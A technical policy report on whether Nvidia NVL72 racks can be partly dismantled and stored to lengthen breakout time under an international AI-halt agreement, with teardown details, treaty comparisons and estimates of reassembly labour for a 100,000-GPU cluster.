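# Rack-Scale AI Systems and Co-Packaged Optics as Obstacles to Separating AI Hardware

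## What does separating AI hardware mean, and why propose it?

Separating AI hardware means removing parts that a training cluster needs, such as switches or cables, and storing them away from the chips that do the computing. A state that had agreed to stop training large AI models would have to reinstall those parts before it could start again, which would give other states some time to notice and act. The idea comes up in discussions of how governments might halt or cap AI development and check on one another. Whether it works depends mainly on how many parts hold a training cluster together and how fast technicians can put them back.

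### Accelerators and the links between them

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common, and Google designs its own, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Companies train the largest models on many thousands of accelerators at once, and a network connects these chips so they can work together as a cluster.

A cluster normally has two networks connecting its accelerators. The scale-up network joins a small group of accelerators with links so fast that the group works almost as one machine. Nvidia's version is NVLink. The scale-out network joins these groups across the data hall, mostly over optical fibre, and gives each chip several times less bandwidth.

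Training constantly uses both the scale-up and scale-out networks. At each step, every group of accelerators runs the model on its own portion of the data and computes a gradient, a list of small corrections with one entry for every adjustable number in the model. The groups then average their gradients so that all copies of the model change in the same way. When a model is too big for one accelerator's memory, engineers also split it across several, which must then exchange intermediate results many times within a single step. Engineers keep these exchanges on the scale-up network where they can, but the averaging of gradients mostly has to cross the scale-out network.

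Suppose the gradient fills 100 gigabytes and the run takes 100,000 steps. Over a link that carries 400 gigabytes a second, one exchange takes a quarter of a second and all of them together about seven hours. Over a link that carries 100 megabytes a second, roughly a good internet connection, one exchange takes about 17 minutes and the whole set a little over three years. (Real systems spread the exchange over many links and overlap it with computation, and engineers can change the algorithm so as to exchange less. The example assumes that they do neither.)

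Running a finished model to answer users (inference) requires much less network traffic than training. Text goes in and out, and copies of the model in different racks don't need to exchange data. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an undated forum post by Joshua Clymer with figures from late 2025, estimates the traffic using Google's numbers. Google was processing 480 trillion tokens (word fragments) a month and owned computing capacity equal to about three million H100s, the Nvidia GPU that policy writers use as a yardstick. At around 100 H100s' worth per rack, that is about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, per rack per second. Every proposal to cut the links between racks relies on inference needing only kilobytes where training needs gigabytes.

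The gap is narrower for AI agents, which work through a long task over many turns. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes recorded runs of coding agents that averaged 157 turns, each adding about 429 tokens to a context of about 32,700. To avoid reprocessing the old context each turn, the system stores the model's intermediate results and loads them back from other machines. For the model DeepSeek-V3.2, this means loading about 22 gigabytes for every quadrillion operations. An H100 does roughly a quadrillion operations a second, so one running at full speed on such jobs would need about a million times the text traffic that Clymer estimates for a whole rack. Operators could store the results closer by or recompute them, so low-bandwidth links would probably make agents slower and more expensive to run but not stop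 them. The claim that inference needs little communication holds for the text itself, but much less for the way companies now run inference.

### Warning time

Separating AI hardware is modeled on nuclear de-alerting, which means any physical change that makes a weapon slower to launch. The best-known form is storing warheads away from their missiles. Each side keeps its weapons but cannot fire them immediately. The time needed to bring the parts back together gives others warning, and an opponent has a chance of seeing the trucks that carry the warheads back. For AI, the accelerators would stay in one place and something they need in order to train together would be kept in another, ideally locked up by another party.

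Reassembly time is the time from a decision to restore the separated hardware until the cluster can train again. Breakout time is broader. It is the time a party that leaves or violates an agreement needs to reach a forbidden capability. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has drafted a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In that draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), breakout time runs from when a group starts trying to create a superintelligence until it succeeds.

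Call reassembly time R, the time the forbidden work takes on a running cluster W, and breakout time B. Then

max(R, W) ≤ B ≤ R + W.

B equals the full sum only if the party can do nothing useful until the cluster is back. Developers could prepare data and test code on single servers in the meantime, so some of R would overlap with W. Reassembly matters more when W is short. Two days of reassembly would add little to a W of one year, but if the party already has nearly everything it needs and W is three weeks, two weeks of reassembly could lengthen B by two-thirds. The time others have to respond is B minus the time they take to notice. Separation may also help them notice sooner, since a convoy of switches leaving a guarded store is easier to spot than a change of software.

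*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two AI powers during which computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. More compute lets a cheater reach the frozen frontier sooner, so the time the weaker country would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years in. In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation becomes unsustainable once the time left to answer a secret advance drops below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9. If separation added one month to the catch-up time and changed nothing else, that point would come at about month 23. This estimate rests on inputs that Gan calls illustrative, so the exact months are not very reliable. It still suggests that a delay of weeks would matter and a delay of hours would not.

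*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that states give four months' notice before withdrawing, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A party that already had chips and network parts could build a new site in the same time. Making separated hardware take much longer than four months to reassemble would therefore add little delay, unless the agreement also controlled the supply of new switches and cables.

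### What has been proposed

Destroying the chips would delay a violator far longer than separating them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if existing chips and their supply chain were taken out of service, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed. They still reject destruction because the world would lose the safe use of existing models, and because they think inspectors can track chips and verify what runs on them. Separation is a middle option between destroying the chips and leaving them alone. The accelerators survive and can keep serving users, but a violator would need longer to resume prohibited work. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue that the design of any halt should consider political viability, AI's benefits and reversibility once safety is assured. In principle, separation does well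 on at least the last two.

Clymer's post has the most concrete version. He suggests disconnecting the high-speed cables between racks, such as those of InfiniBand, a network type common in AI clusters, and replacing them with copper connections that run at internet speed. He puts the capacity of the existing cables at about 400 gigabytes a second. Copper connections running at, for example, 100 megabytes a second would cut that by a factor of 4,000, as in the worked example above. He also compares five ways of restricting communication and asks whether governments could implement each one securely with a year of lead time. He gives an unqualified yes only to removing interconnect and to using a device that limits bandwidth.

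Clymer wants to slow training while inference continues, but he does not discuss where the unplugged cables would go or how long reconnecting them would take. He doubts that low-bandwidth links alone would slow training much, because developers could adapt their methods. He considers limits practical for cables between racks (the post has "intra-rack", evidently a slip) but less so for "the dense copper back-plate connecting GPUs on server racks".

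The MIRI draft instead approaches the problem through the chips. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and puts runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. To enforce this, it defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so an operator below the threshold could reach the lower limit but would find the upper one impractical. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party must gather its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. Inspectors then monitor what the chips do, and where they cannot get enough assurance, operators must power the hardware off.

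These rules give no credit for separating chips. Chips count as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between servers total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a job. A hall full of GPUs with every network cable removed would therefore still be a covered cluster. Parties also may not "disaggregate" chips to get below the threshold. Scher and colleagues have good reason for this, since they worry that a state will scatter its chips to hide them. But an agreement that used separation as a safeguard would need its own provisions for inspectors to be present when parts are removed and for a record of where the parts went. The draft offers a place to start, because the register must also list the interconnects that belong to each cluster.

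Nobody seems to have explicitly proposed storing switches, cables or other parts away from the accelerators. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five of the eight include limits on bandwidth or latency (the delay on a link), four include kill-switches, and one, the MIRI draft, includes moving chips into monitored facilities. Storing parts separately is not one of the categories, nor is it among the technical measures that Barnett and colleagues list, which include interconnect limits and kill-switches. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because Koopmanschap and Barten left out papers that introduce only a single policy, which might include a paper on separation alone.

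Two other works come close to this idea. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its open research questions how countries could use compute to lengthen breakout times, for example by dismantling data centres, chips or chip production. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) applies nuclear-style inspections to sites that store AI chips, and mentions a storage period before elimination as a possible alternative. In that paper, the stored items are whole chips, which could not serve users while in storage.

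The 2025 list of questions also includes a problem for separation, which helps only as long as the forbidden capability needs a cluster. If a country already has AI systems that can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even on limited compute. In that case, the list suggests deleting those systems and falling back on weaker ones.

### The eight-GPU server

Separation is easiest to picture on the kind of machine that was standard before rack-scale systems, such as Nvidia's DGX SuperPOD, which Wu and colleagues describe. Each server holds eight GPUs, which NVLink connects inside the box. Each GPU also has its own network card, which carries 400 gigabits a second to other servers, so a server's eight cards together carry 400 gigabytes a second, the figure Clymer uses. The cards connect to switches in separate boxes, often in other racks, and the longer links run over fibre.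 At each end of a fibre is a pluggable transceiver, a finger-length module that converts electrical signals to light and back. A technician can slide it out of its socket by hand.

For a cluster of eight-GPU servers, separation simply means unplugging the fibres, crating the transceivers and, if the agreement goes that far, removing the switches. The accelerators can stay in their servers. Each server is still a working computer that can run many models for users and, if its GPUs are H100s, is at half the MIRI threshold on its own. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, one such server would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations.

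Inspectors would also have to check each server's storage card, which is easy to miss. It connects to a separate network and carries up to another 400 gigabits a second. If an agreement removed only the compute network, the storage card would still provide one-eighth of that network's bandwidth, or sixteen times the 25 gigabits a second in the MIRI definition.

Technicians can reinsert transceivers by hand as easily as they remove them, and a party with enough people could do so at many servers at once. Transceivers are also small, interchangeable, and sold by many firms, so a government could keep a hidden stock of spares and reconnect its servers without delay. Switches are bulkier and would be harder to hide. An agreement that stored only the transceivers would therefore rely on the part that is easiest to replace.

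Newer AI hardware has fewer connections that can be easily unplugged. In 2024 Nvidia released the NVL72, a rack that extends NVLink from eight GPUs to 72 through copper cabling at its back. Since 2025, switch makers have announced models with the optics inside the chip package instead of in a separate transceiver module. The MIRI draft names the first version of the NVL72, the GB200, as an example of a covered cluster, and a single rack meets the draft's threshold by itself. If inspectors removed every fibre from a hall of these racks, each rack would still be a connected group of 72 GPUs, nine times as many as in the older eight-GPU groups. The GPUs would be connected by the kind of copper backplane on which Clymer thought limits would be less practical. Can inspectors still take such a machine apart, and would reassembling it take long enough to give anyone warning?

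## What holds an NVL72 rack together?

An NVL72 is a cabinet about 2.2 metres tall that holds 27 flat units, called trays, which slide in like drawers. Eighteen are compute trays, which hold the 72 GPUs, and nine are switch trays, which hold the chips that pass NVLink traffic between them. Nvidia has sold two generations of the design, the GB200 and its successor the GB300, in compatible frames. Technicians can pull the trays out of either one, but they can't take a compute tray apart chip by chip, because the joints get more permanent closer to the silicon.

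### Inside a compute tray

Both generations use Nvidia's Blackwell GPU. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, a link of 10 terabytes a second joins the chip's two silicon dies so closely that they operate as one GPU. Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the dies. Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* identifies the packaging method as CoWoS-L, which bonds the dies and memory onto a shared base. Nobody can unplug the memory from a finished GPU, so an agreement could not require the memory and processors to be stored in different places.

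The package then goes onto a circuit board that carries two GPUs and one Grace CPU, Nvidia's general-purpose processor. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra "B300" AI GPUs For GB300 Servers* (2024) describes the GPUs as permanently soldered to this board. The CPU's memory is also soldered, according to *Nvidia's Christmas Present* by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. A GB200 compute tray contains two of these boards, so pulling one tray removes four GPUs and two CPUs.

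SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia planned to make this connection detachable in the GB300 by putting each GPU on a module that plugs into a socket. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, citing the Financial Times, later reported that Nvidia had gone back to the older board, which rules out replacing single GPUs. Wccftech's *NVIDIA recent switch to the Bianca compute board from Cordelia* quotes analysts at the bank KeyBanc who believed that the socket was losing signal. The analysts were outside Nvidia, but their explanation fits the rest of the rack, where signal strength also limits how far apart the parts can be.

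Accounts of the GB300's board differ. Glenn Lockwood, who publishes notes on supercomputer hardware, describes a single board with all four GPUs and both CPUs. Lenovo, which sells the rack, lists two boards with two GPUs each. The difference would matter for repairs, but either way the smallest unit that slides out of the rack has four GPUs.

Outside the board, parts connect with plugs. In the GB200, power enters each board through eight connectors, and the network cards sit on a smaller board that plugs in on top (Patel, Chu and Tseng, *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, 2024). With the tray out and open, a technician could remove a whole board.

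All of the tray's network ports are at the front, including four 400-gigabit ports for the scale-out network, one per GPU. NVLink, power and coolant connect at the back. Inspectors could therefore work at the front to cut the rack off from other racks, but to divide the rack itself they would have to deal with the connections at the back.

### Switch trays and cable cartridges

In the older eight-GPU H100 server, copper traces connect the GPUs to NVLink switch chips on the same circuit board, so a technician could not remove NVLink and leave the GPUs working. In the NVL72, Nvidia moved the switch chips into their own trays, two chips to a tray. In this one respect the rack is easier to divide than the older server, because the parts that link the GPUs now come out separately from the GPUs.

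In Nvidia's (2025) reference design for clusters of GB200 racks, every GPU has 18 NVLink links, one to each of the rack's 18 switch chips. Any GPU can therefore reach any other through one switch chip. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) describes the same layout in the GB300.

The wires between GPUs and switches run through four cable cartridges, which stand upright at the back of the rack. A cartridge is a block of copper wires inside a protective case, with connectors where the trays meet it. Lenovo lists the cartridges as a separate component that Nvidia supplies, and notes that some customers' racks may not have them fitted. (Nvidia's later Kyber rack drops them in favour of a midplane, a circuit board that trays plug into.)

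Nvidia's descriptions conflict on whether the cables contain electronics. Nvidia (2024), a post about sharing the rack's design with the Open Compute Project, an industry group for open hardware, calls them active, meaning that they contain chips to boost the signal. *Hardware*, a page of Nvidia's GB200 user guide, calls the cartridge passive. The cartridge is more likely to be passive, with only wire and connectors, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented copper as a way to avoid such chips.

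### Counting the cables

Nvidia puts the number of cables at "over 5,000", and the exact figure follows from the wiring. With 72 GPUs and 18 links each, the rack has

72 × 18 = 1,296 links.

A copper link at these speeds uses differential pairs, which are two wires that carry opposite versions of one signal in one direction. Patel and colleagues give the capacity of a pair as 200 gigabits a second, and Lockwood gives the capacity of a link as 400 gigabits a second each way. A link therefore needs two pairs out and two pairs back, four altogether, and

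1,296 × 4 = 5,184 pairs.

Each cable contains one pair, so this is also the number of cables. The count from the other end agrees. Patel and colleagues report that each switch tray has four connectors of 144 pairs, or 576 pairs, and nine trays make 5,184. This check is useful because it relies on the size of the connectors and not on the speed of the links. (Nvidia's usual figure of 1.8 terabytes a second per GPU adds both directions together. One direction is 900 gigabytes a second, which takes 36 pairs.)

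The 18 chips in the switch trays have 72 ports each, or 1,296 in total, and the GPUs' 1,296 links use all of them. Lenovo calls the GB300's switch trays "non-scalable" because they have no spare ports to extend the NVLink network beyond the rack.

Someone taking the rack apart could disconnect the 5,184 cables in groups, because they end in 72 connectors on the compute side, one per GPU, and 36 on the switch side. Each connector has one half on a tray and the other on a cartridge. Each compute tray has four GPUs and the rack has four cartridges, so each cartridge probably connects one GPU in every compute tray. If so, removing one cartridge would cut 18 GPUs off from NVLink completely, while removing one switch tray would reduce every GPU's NVLink bandwidth by a ninth.

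### Why Nvidia used copper

Huang explained the choice of copper when he announced the rack in March 2024. *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) quotes him as saying that optical links would have needed transceivers and retimers (chips that clean up a signal along the way), which would have used 20 kilowatts. With copper, he said, Nvidia had done it "completely for free".

Patel and colleagues checked the figure. The 72 GPUs together send 518.4 terabits a second in one direction. Carrying that over optical links would take 648 transceivers of 1.6 terabits a second each, counting both ends of every link. At about 30 watts each, they would use 19.4 kilowatts, about a sixth of the rack's total power of roughly 120 kilowatts. The team also estimated that the transceivers would cost Nvidia about $550,000 per rack, or the customer $2.2 million at Nvidia's usual margin, and would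 fail more often than copper. The prices are outside estimates from 2024, but the power figure follows from the bandwidth and is hard to dispute.

Copper's drawback is that a fast electrical signal fades over a short distance. Nvidia announced a version of the GB200 that would join 576 GPUs over NVLink across several racks. Patel and colleagues concluded that the links between its two layers of switches were too long for copper and would have to be optical, which would add $5.6 million in parts. They expected practically no one to buy this version. With copper alone, NVLink can join only as many GPUs as fit within reach of the cables.

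Nearly everything unusual about the rack follows from this. Huang put the total length of the cables at two miles, which works out to about 62 centimetres per cable. The 27 trays form a stack only 1.2 metres high, with the switch trays between ten compute trays on one side and eight on the other, so that no GPU is far from a switch. Nvidia also used slots 44.5 millimetres high instead of the 48 millimetres common in Open Compute racks. In *Case Study*, Norton (2025), an Nvidia mechanical engineer, says that the tighter spacing improves the NVLink signal. He puts the saving over the whole stack at about 120 millimetres, although the slot heights alone account for only 96.

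Packing the GPUs so closely concentrates the heat. According to Patel and colleagues, a GB200 rack uses 120 kilowatts, compared with about 40 for a dense rack of air-cooled H100 servers, and this is the main reason for liquid cooling. Lockwood (2025), in *GTC 2025 recap*, reports that Nvidia was preparing 600-kilowatt racks for around 2027, and explains that a rack turns power into output more efficiently when more GPUs fit within the reach of copper links.

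Many data halls could not supply 120 kilowatts to one rack in 2024, so Nvidia also offered a version that split the 72 GPUs across two neighbouring racks. In this version, 162 additional copper cables connect the two racks' switch trays through ports on the front. Patel and colleagues expected most early buyers to choose it. Inspectors could cut this version's NVLink group in half just by unplugging the front cables. They could not do this with Lenovo's GB300, which has no such ports.

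Copper replaced optics only within the rack. Patel and Nishball point out that each GPU in an NVL72 still has one port on the scale-out network, so a cluster needs as many transceivers per GPU as before. Each port carries 50 gigabytes a second each way, one-eighteenth as much as the GPU's NVLink connection.

### How the trays connect to the frame

Everything at the back of a tray connects through blind-mate connectors, which engage as the tray slides into its slot, so nobody has to reach behind the rack to attach a cable or hose. ServeTheHome's *This is the NVIDIA MGX 44RU Manifold for Liquid Cooling* describes power, NVLink and the coolant tubes all connecting this way.

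Every tray gets its power by clipping onto the busbar, a metal bar down the middle of the back. Six to eight power shelves at the top and bottom of the rack feed the bar at about 50 volts. At that voltage, 120 kilowatts is 2,400 amps, more than the bar's rating of 1,400. Presumably this works because about half of the current enters at each end. Coolant flows through two vertical pipes called manifolds, one for cool liquid coming in and one for warm liquid going out, each with a connection for every tray. Nvidia lets the tray's coolant fittings float slightly so that they line up even if the tray goes in a little crooked.

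Pushing so many contacts together takes a lot of force. Nvidia puts the total mating force between the rack's components and its frame at 6,000 pounds (about 2.7 tonnes), and added more than 100 pounds of steel to withstand it. If that total covers all 27 trays, each needs about 220 pounds on average. Switch trays probably need more than compute trays because they have twice as many wire pairs. The connectors can still be opened despite the force needed to close them, and Nvidia fitted latches and slide rails partly to make maintenance easier.

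The table lists the joints in a GB200 rack, from the chip outwards.

| Joint | Type | Number per rack | Comes apart in the data hall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory stack to GPU package | Bonded | 576 | No |
| GPU or CPU to circuit board | Soldered | 108 | No |
| Circuit board to compute tray | Plugged, inside the tray | 36 | Yes, with the tray out and open |
| Compute tray to cable cartridges | Plugged, blind-mate | 72 connectors | Yes |
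| Switch tray to cable cartridges | Plugged, blind-mate | 36 connectors | Yes |
| Cable cartridge to frame | Mounted at the back | 4 | Yes, as a whole block |
| Tray to busbar | Plugged, blind-mate | 27 trays | Yes |
| Tray to coolant manifolds | Plugged, blind-mate | 27 trays | Yes |
| Optical fibre to compute tray | Plugged by hand, at the front | 72 ports | Yes |

### One machine that comes apart

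Each of the 18 compute trays in an NVL72 rack is a separate computer with its own copy of the operating system, and a very fast network connects them. The rack's 72 GPUs still work much like a single GPU. Each can read data from a GPU in another tray at the same speed as from one in its own, and software can spread a single model across all of them.

Above the level of the circuit board, the hardware is modular rather than "fused". Nvidia lists "improved serviceability with modular building blocks" as a design aim. Lenovo recommends that customers who want repairs by the next business day keep spare compute and switch trays on site, equal to about 2% of their order. For a cluster of 128 racks, that would be about 23 spare switch trays, enough to equip two and a half racks. An agreement that put the switch trays in storage would have to collect the spares as well.

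Nvidia's rules on who may service a rack are more restrictive than the rack's mechanical design. The GB200 service manual (Nvidia, 2025) lists only power supplies, their management modules and cache drives as parts that customers can replace themselves, and refers customers to Nvidia support for everything else. These terms of service would not physically stop a government with trained technicians from removing a tray. But a country that lost Nvidia's support would have to rely on its own people to reassemble the racks, and there is almost no public information on how many people outside Nvidia and its partners can do this.

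The switch trays are the obvious parts to remove, because all 18 of a GPU's NVLink links end at a switch chip. Without them, even two GPUs on the same board have no NVLink connection to each other. Those two can still exchange data through the CPU they share, and they can reach the GPUs on the compute tray's other board through a link between the two boards' CPUs. Patel and colleagues put that link at up to 300 gigabytes a second each way, while Norton's diagram shows about 150. Taking out the nine switch trays would reduce the largest closely connected group from 72 GPUs to four, without removing any GPUs. Nvidia's software could probably run normally on such a rack with some adjustment, because each compute tray starts up as its own computer.

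To separate the hardware within a rack, inspectors would have to remove the switch trays and also either the fibres or their transceivers. The four network ports at the front of each compute tray together carry 1,600 gigabits a second, 64 times the limit at which the MIRI draft treats servers as networked. If only the switch trays were removed, the compute trays would still form an ordinary cluster, with links slower than NVLink but fast enough for training.

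The switch trays also weigh less than the compute trays. According to Lenovo, a GB300 switch tray weighs 17 kilograms and a compute tray 29, so a rack's nine switch trays weigh about 150 kilograms and its 18 compute trays about 520. For 128 racks, which hold 9,216 GPUs, an agreement would require storing 1,152 switch trays, weighing about 20 tonnes in total.

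## How long does it take to take racks apart and put them back?

Two trained people can probably take a tray out of an NVL72 rack, or put one back, in 20 to 60 minutes. At that pace, 400 technicians could reconnect a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in four days to two weeks, not counting transport. Both figures are estimates. Neither Nvidia nor Lenovo seems to publish a time for the whole job, but Lenovo publishes the steps and gives times for a few of them.

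### Removing and refitting a tray

To remove a compute tray, a technician powers it off and unplugs the cables at its front. They open the handles and slide the tray out until it stops, then press a latch on each side to free it and move it onto a lift. They put four covers over the NVLink connectors at the back and two caps over the coolant fittings, and take off the sliding rails. This should take a few minutes and is much like pulling out an ordinary server.

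Liquid cooling adds the slower steps. In Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray*, the technician attaches a drain hose to one coolant fitting and an air compressor to the other, then blows the coolant out at 25 psi for about five minutes. Next they flush the tray with nitrogen and leave it filled to 25 psi, presumably to keep air and moisture out of the metal channels. They write the date, time, pressure, coolant type and their name on a tag. If the tray is leaving the site, they seal it in a bag with a tamper label and pack it in a padded carton, with at most four cartons to a pallet. This would suit inspectors, since the normal repair process already produces a signed record for each tray and a seal for each one that leaves the site.

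Putting a tray back reverses the process. Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack* tells the technician to release the nitrogen, pump coolant in until no more bubbles come out, and open and close a valve three to five times to clear trapped air. They screw the rails back on to a set torque, take off the covers, and push the tray in until the handles lock. If any connector is damaged, missing, or dirty inside, Lenovo tells them to use a new tray.

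Switch trays need the same cooling work and nearly the same equipment, according to Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* and *Install an NVLink switch tray to the rack*. The pump, compressor, nitrogen cylinder, two five-litre containers and lift are easy to buy. The hose kits that fit the trays may be harder to get, since Lenovo expects its own service staff or a customer that maintains its own racks to supply them.

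Lenovo's *NVLink switch tray replacement (trained technician only)* allows only people certified by Lenovo Service to replace the switch trays, and its *Hardware replacement procedures* also allows only trained technicians to replace compute trays, cable cartridges, coolant manifolds and the busbar. Customers can change power supplies and some storage drives without that training.

Both companies warn against pulling out several trays at once, because the rack could tip over. Technicians drain and fill each tray away from the rack, which limits the delay from this rule because a second crew can start on the next tray while the first is still handling coolant.

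### Removing a cable cartridge

A cable cartridge contains no coolant, but it sits behind everything else. Lenovo's *Remove a cable cartridge from the rack* begins with taking out all 27 trays. Technicians then unplug the rack's power connector (which may take two people), loosen 54 screws in a fixed order, lift off a support bracket and pull the cartridge out. Most of the work goes into reaching the cartridges, so removing all four takes little longer than removing one.

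Putting the cartridges back is more delicate. Lenovo's *Install a cable cartridge to the rack* recommends that two people lift each cartridge, lay it upside down on foam and inspect its connectors one at a time, replacing each dust cover before removing the next. They then slide the cartridges in, tighten the 54 screws to a set torque, again in a fixed order, and refit the 27 trays.

### What stays connected after each removal

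If inspectors remove some of the compute trays, the GPUs left in the rack can still all reach one another over NVLink. Each tray holds four GPUs, so removing half of the trays leaves a group of 36. The removed GPUs have no power or cooling and cannot serve users, so negotiators would choose this only if they wanted the chips themselves in storage.

The rack's wiring implies that taking out the nine switch trays leaves 18 groups of four GPUs. The scale-out network and two other networks still connect these groups. In Nvidia's *Appendix B*, which lists the parts for clusters of GB300 racks, each compute tray has four 800-gigabit network cards for the scale-out network and a 400-gigabit card for storage and management traffic. A separate one-gigabit network connects the equipment for monitoring and control. If inspectors removed the switch trays and disconnected the scale-out network, the storage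 cards would still link the compute trays, as such cards link the machines in a cluster of eight-GPU servers.

The trays need some connection to serve users, so inspectors would have to replace the storage card's link with a slower one. A one-gigabit port could carry several thousand times the text traffic that Clymer estimates for a whole rack, but it would be far too slow to reload the stored context that coding agents use.

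Unplugging the fibres disconnects the rack from the others but leaves all 72 GPUs connected by NVLink. Nvidia's parts list has 180 fibres per rack, 144 for the scale-out network and 36 for the storage cards, with 108 transceivers at the trays' end.

Removing all four cable cartridges separates the GPUs exactly as removing the switch trays does, because the switch chips stay in the rack but no wires reach them. The choice between the two therefore depends on how much work each takes to remove and put back.

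Removing only a few switch trays would probably not stop a rack from training, since each GPU would keep most of its NVLink bandwidth. *What Comes Next*, a post by CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia hardware, describes software in the newer Vera Rubin rack that reroutes NVLink traffic around faults so the rack keeps running. That software handles failures, but an operator could presumably also use it to run a rack with trays deliberately removed.

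### An estimate for 100,000 GPUs

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs fills 1,389 NVL72 racks. These hold 25,002 compute trays, 12,501 switch trays and 5,556 cartridges, and Nvidia's parts list implies about 250,000 fibres at the racks. How long a crew takes on each part is a guess, starting from the steps above:

- **Trays:** a crew of two takes 20 minutes per tray at best and an hour at worst, in either direction. The low figure allows five minutes for draining and about fifteen for everything else. The high figure allows for inexperienced crews and for waiting to use a lift.
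- **Cartridges:** the trays come out and go straight back, so the coolant can stay in them. Each of the 54 tray movements takes 10 to 30 minutes. The bracket and cartridges add one to three hours, which makes 10 to 30 hours per rack for a crew of two.
- **Fibres:** one technician takes one to three minutes per fibre.

The table gives times for two workforces, one of 400 technicians split between two ten-hour shifts a day and one of 40 technicians on a single ten-hour shift. Each time covers either taking the racks apart or putting them back, which take about equally long.

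| Part | Number | Technician-hours | Days with 400 technicians | Days with 40 technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibres | 250,020 | 4,200–12,500 | 1–3 | 10–31 |
| Switch trays | 12,501 | 8,300–25,000 | 2–6 | 21–63 |
| Compute trays | 25,002 | 16,700–50,000 | 4–13 | 42–125 |
| Cable cartridges | 5,556 | 27,800–83,300 | 7–21 | 69–208 |

Storing the switch trays and unplugging the fibres would take 12,500 to 37,500 technician-hours, or three to nine days for the larger workforce and one to three months for the smaller. Even the smaller workforce could therefore finish within the 120 days that the MIRI draft gives parties to gather their chips into declared facilities. At $100 an hour, the high estimate comes to $3.75 million in labour, while the GPUs would cost more than $3 billion even at the H100 price that the draft assumes.

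Reinstalling the cartridges takes about three times as much work as reinstalling the switch trays, so storing the cartridges would delay a violator longer. But removing them takes about as long as putting them back, so the parties would spend that time up front. To serve users in the meantime, the parties would have to put the compute trays back after taking out the cartridges, and a violator would have to pull all the compute trays out again to reinstall the cartridges.

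These times depend heavily on the number of technicians. With one crew per rack, about 2,800 people in total, technicians could reinstall the switch trays and fibres in 4.5 to 13.5 hours. A government that planned to break an agreement could train those people in advance, and the technicians who had taken the racks apart would already know most of the job.

A violator also wouldn't have to reconnect every rack before starting to train. The larger workforce could reconnect 139 racks, or about 10,000 GPUs, in 6 to 19 working hours, and the violator could train on those while crews reconnected the rest. The warning time would then depend on how useful a partial cluster is, which may differ a lot between forbidden projects.

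Transport could add more time than the work on the racks, depending on where the parts are stored. If switch trays pack like compute trays, four to a pallet, the cluster's trays fill about 3,100 pallets, or around 120 lorry loads at 26 pallets each. But the trays weigh only about 210 tonnes in total, so a violator willing to risk some damage could pack them into far fewer lorries. Storing the parts on the same site would save the violator most of this time, but storing them in another country would add at least several days and require that country's consent.

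### Tests and damage

Technicians would still have to test the racks after refitting the parts. In its service manual, Nvidia recommends a stress test of a system's GPUs, processors, memory and storage after any servicing. The test takes about 20 minutes. Each compute tray runs its own operating system, so operators can probably test many trays at once.

Nvidia also sells management software, Mission Control, that automates longer tests. It first checks each tray's components and firmware, then measures memory speed and the bandwidth between GPUs across the rack, and finally runs the whole rack under heavy load for an extended period. Single-rack testing has a default limit of four hours, which operators can change, and they can select several racks for the same run. Later stages test the connections between racks and train a small language model on mock data. If operators replace hardware,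 Nvidia recommends restarting the tests from the beginning. If everything passes, the tests probably add a day or two. An operator in a hurry could cut them short and accept more crashes during training.

Switch trays also need the right settings before they work. According to Nvidia's *System Control and Configuration*, operators start the switch trays before the compute trays, and each switch tray boots with a configuration specific to its rack. Trays that come back to different racks would need new settings from the management software. Their firmware might also be out of date after long storage if the operator had kept updating the compute trays. A violator could prepare for both of these software problems in advance.

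Mechanical damage could slow things down more, since an update can't fix a bent contact. Wear is unlikely to matter much. Storing and returning a switch tray means unplugging and replugging its connectors once, and computer backplane connectors generally survive many more cycles than that. Storing the cartridges takes two cycles, because the trays go in once without them and again once the cartridges are back. Dirt is a bigger risk, and Lenovo's covers and inspections exist largely to prevent it.

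There are no public figures for how many trays would fail after storage. Suppose 5% did, which is probably pessimistic. That would be 625 switch trays, and if the failures were spread at random, 37% of the racks would have at least one. But technicians could move working trays between racks. The 11,876 working trays would fill 1,319 racks, so about 95,000 of the 100,000 GPUs would be back on full NVLink without any spares. Sorting and retesting the trays would take the violator a few days.

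Leaks could delay individual racks. Every switch tray has two coolant fittings, so putting all the trays back means reconnecting about 25,000 fittings, each next to a bar that carries thousands of amps. In some data halls, several racks share one cooling loop, and work on one rack can disturb the others. CoreWeave says the valves it has developed for Vera Rubin racks let technicians drain one rack while the others keep running. These valves speed up repairs, and they would also let a violator refit a hall in stages without stopping the racks already refitted.

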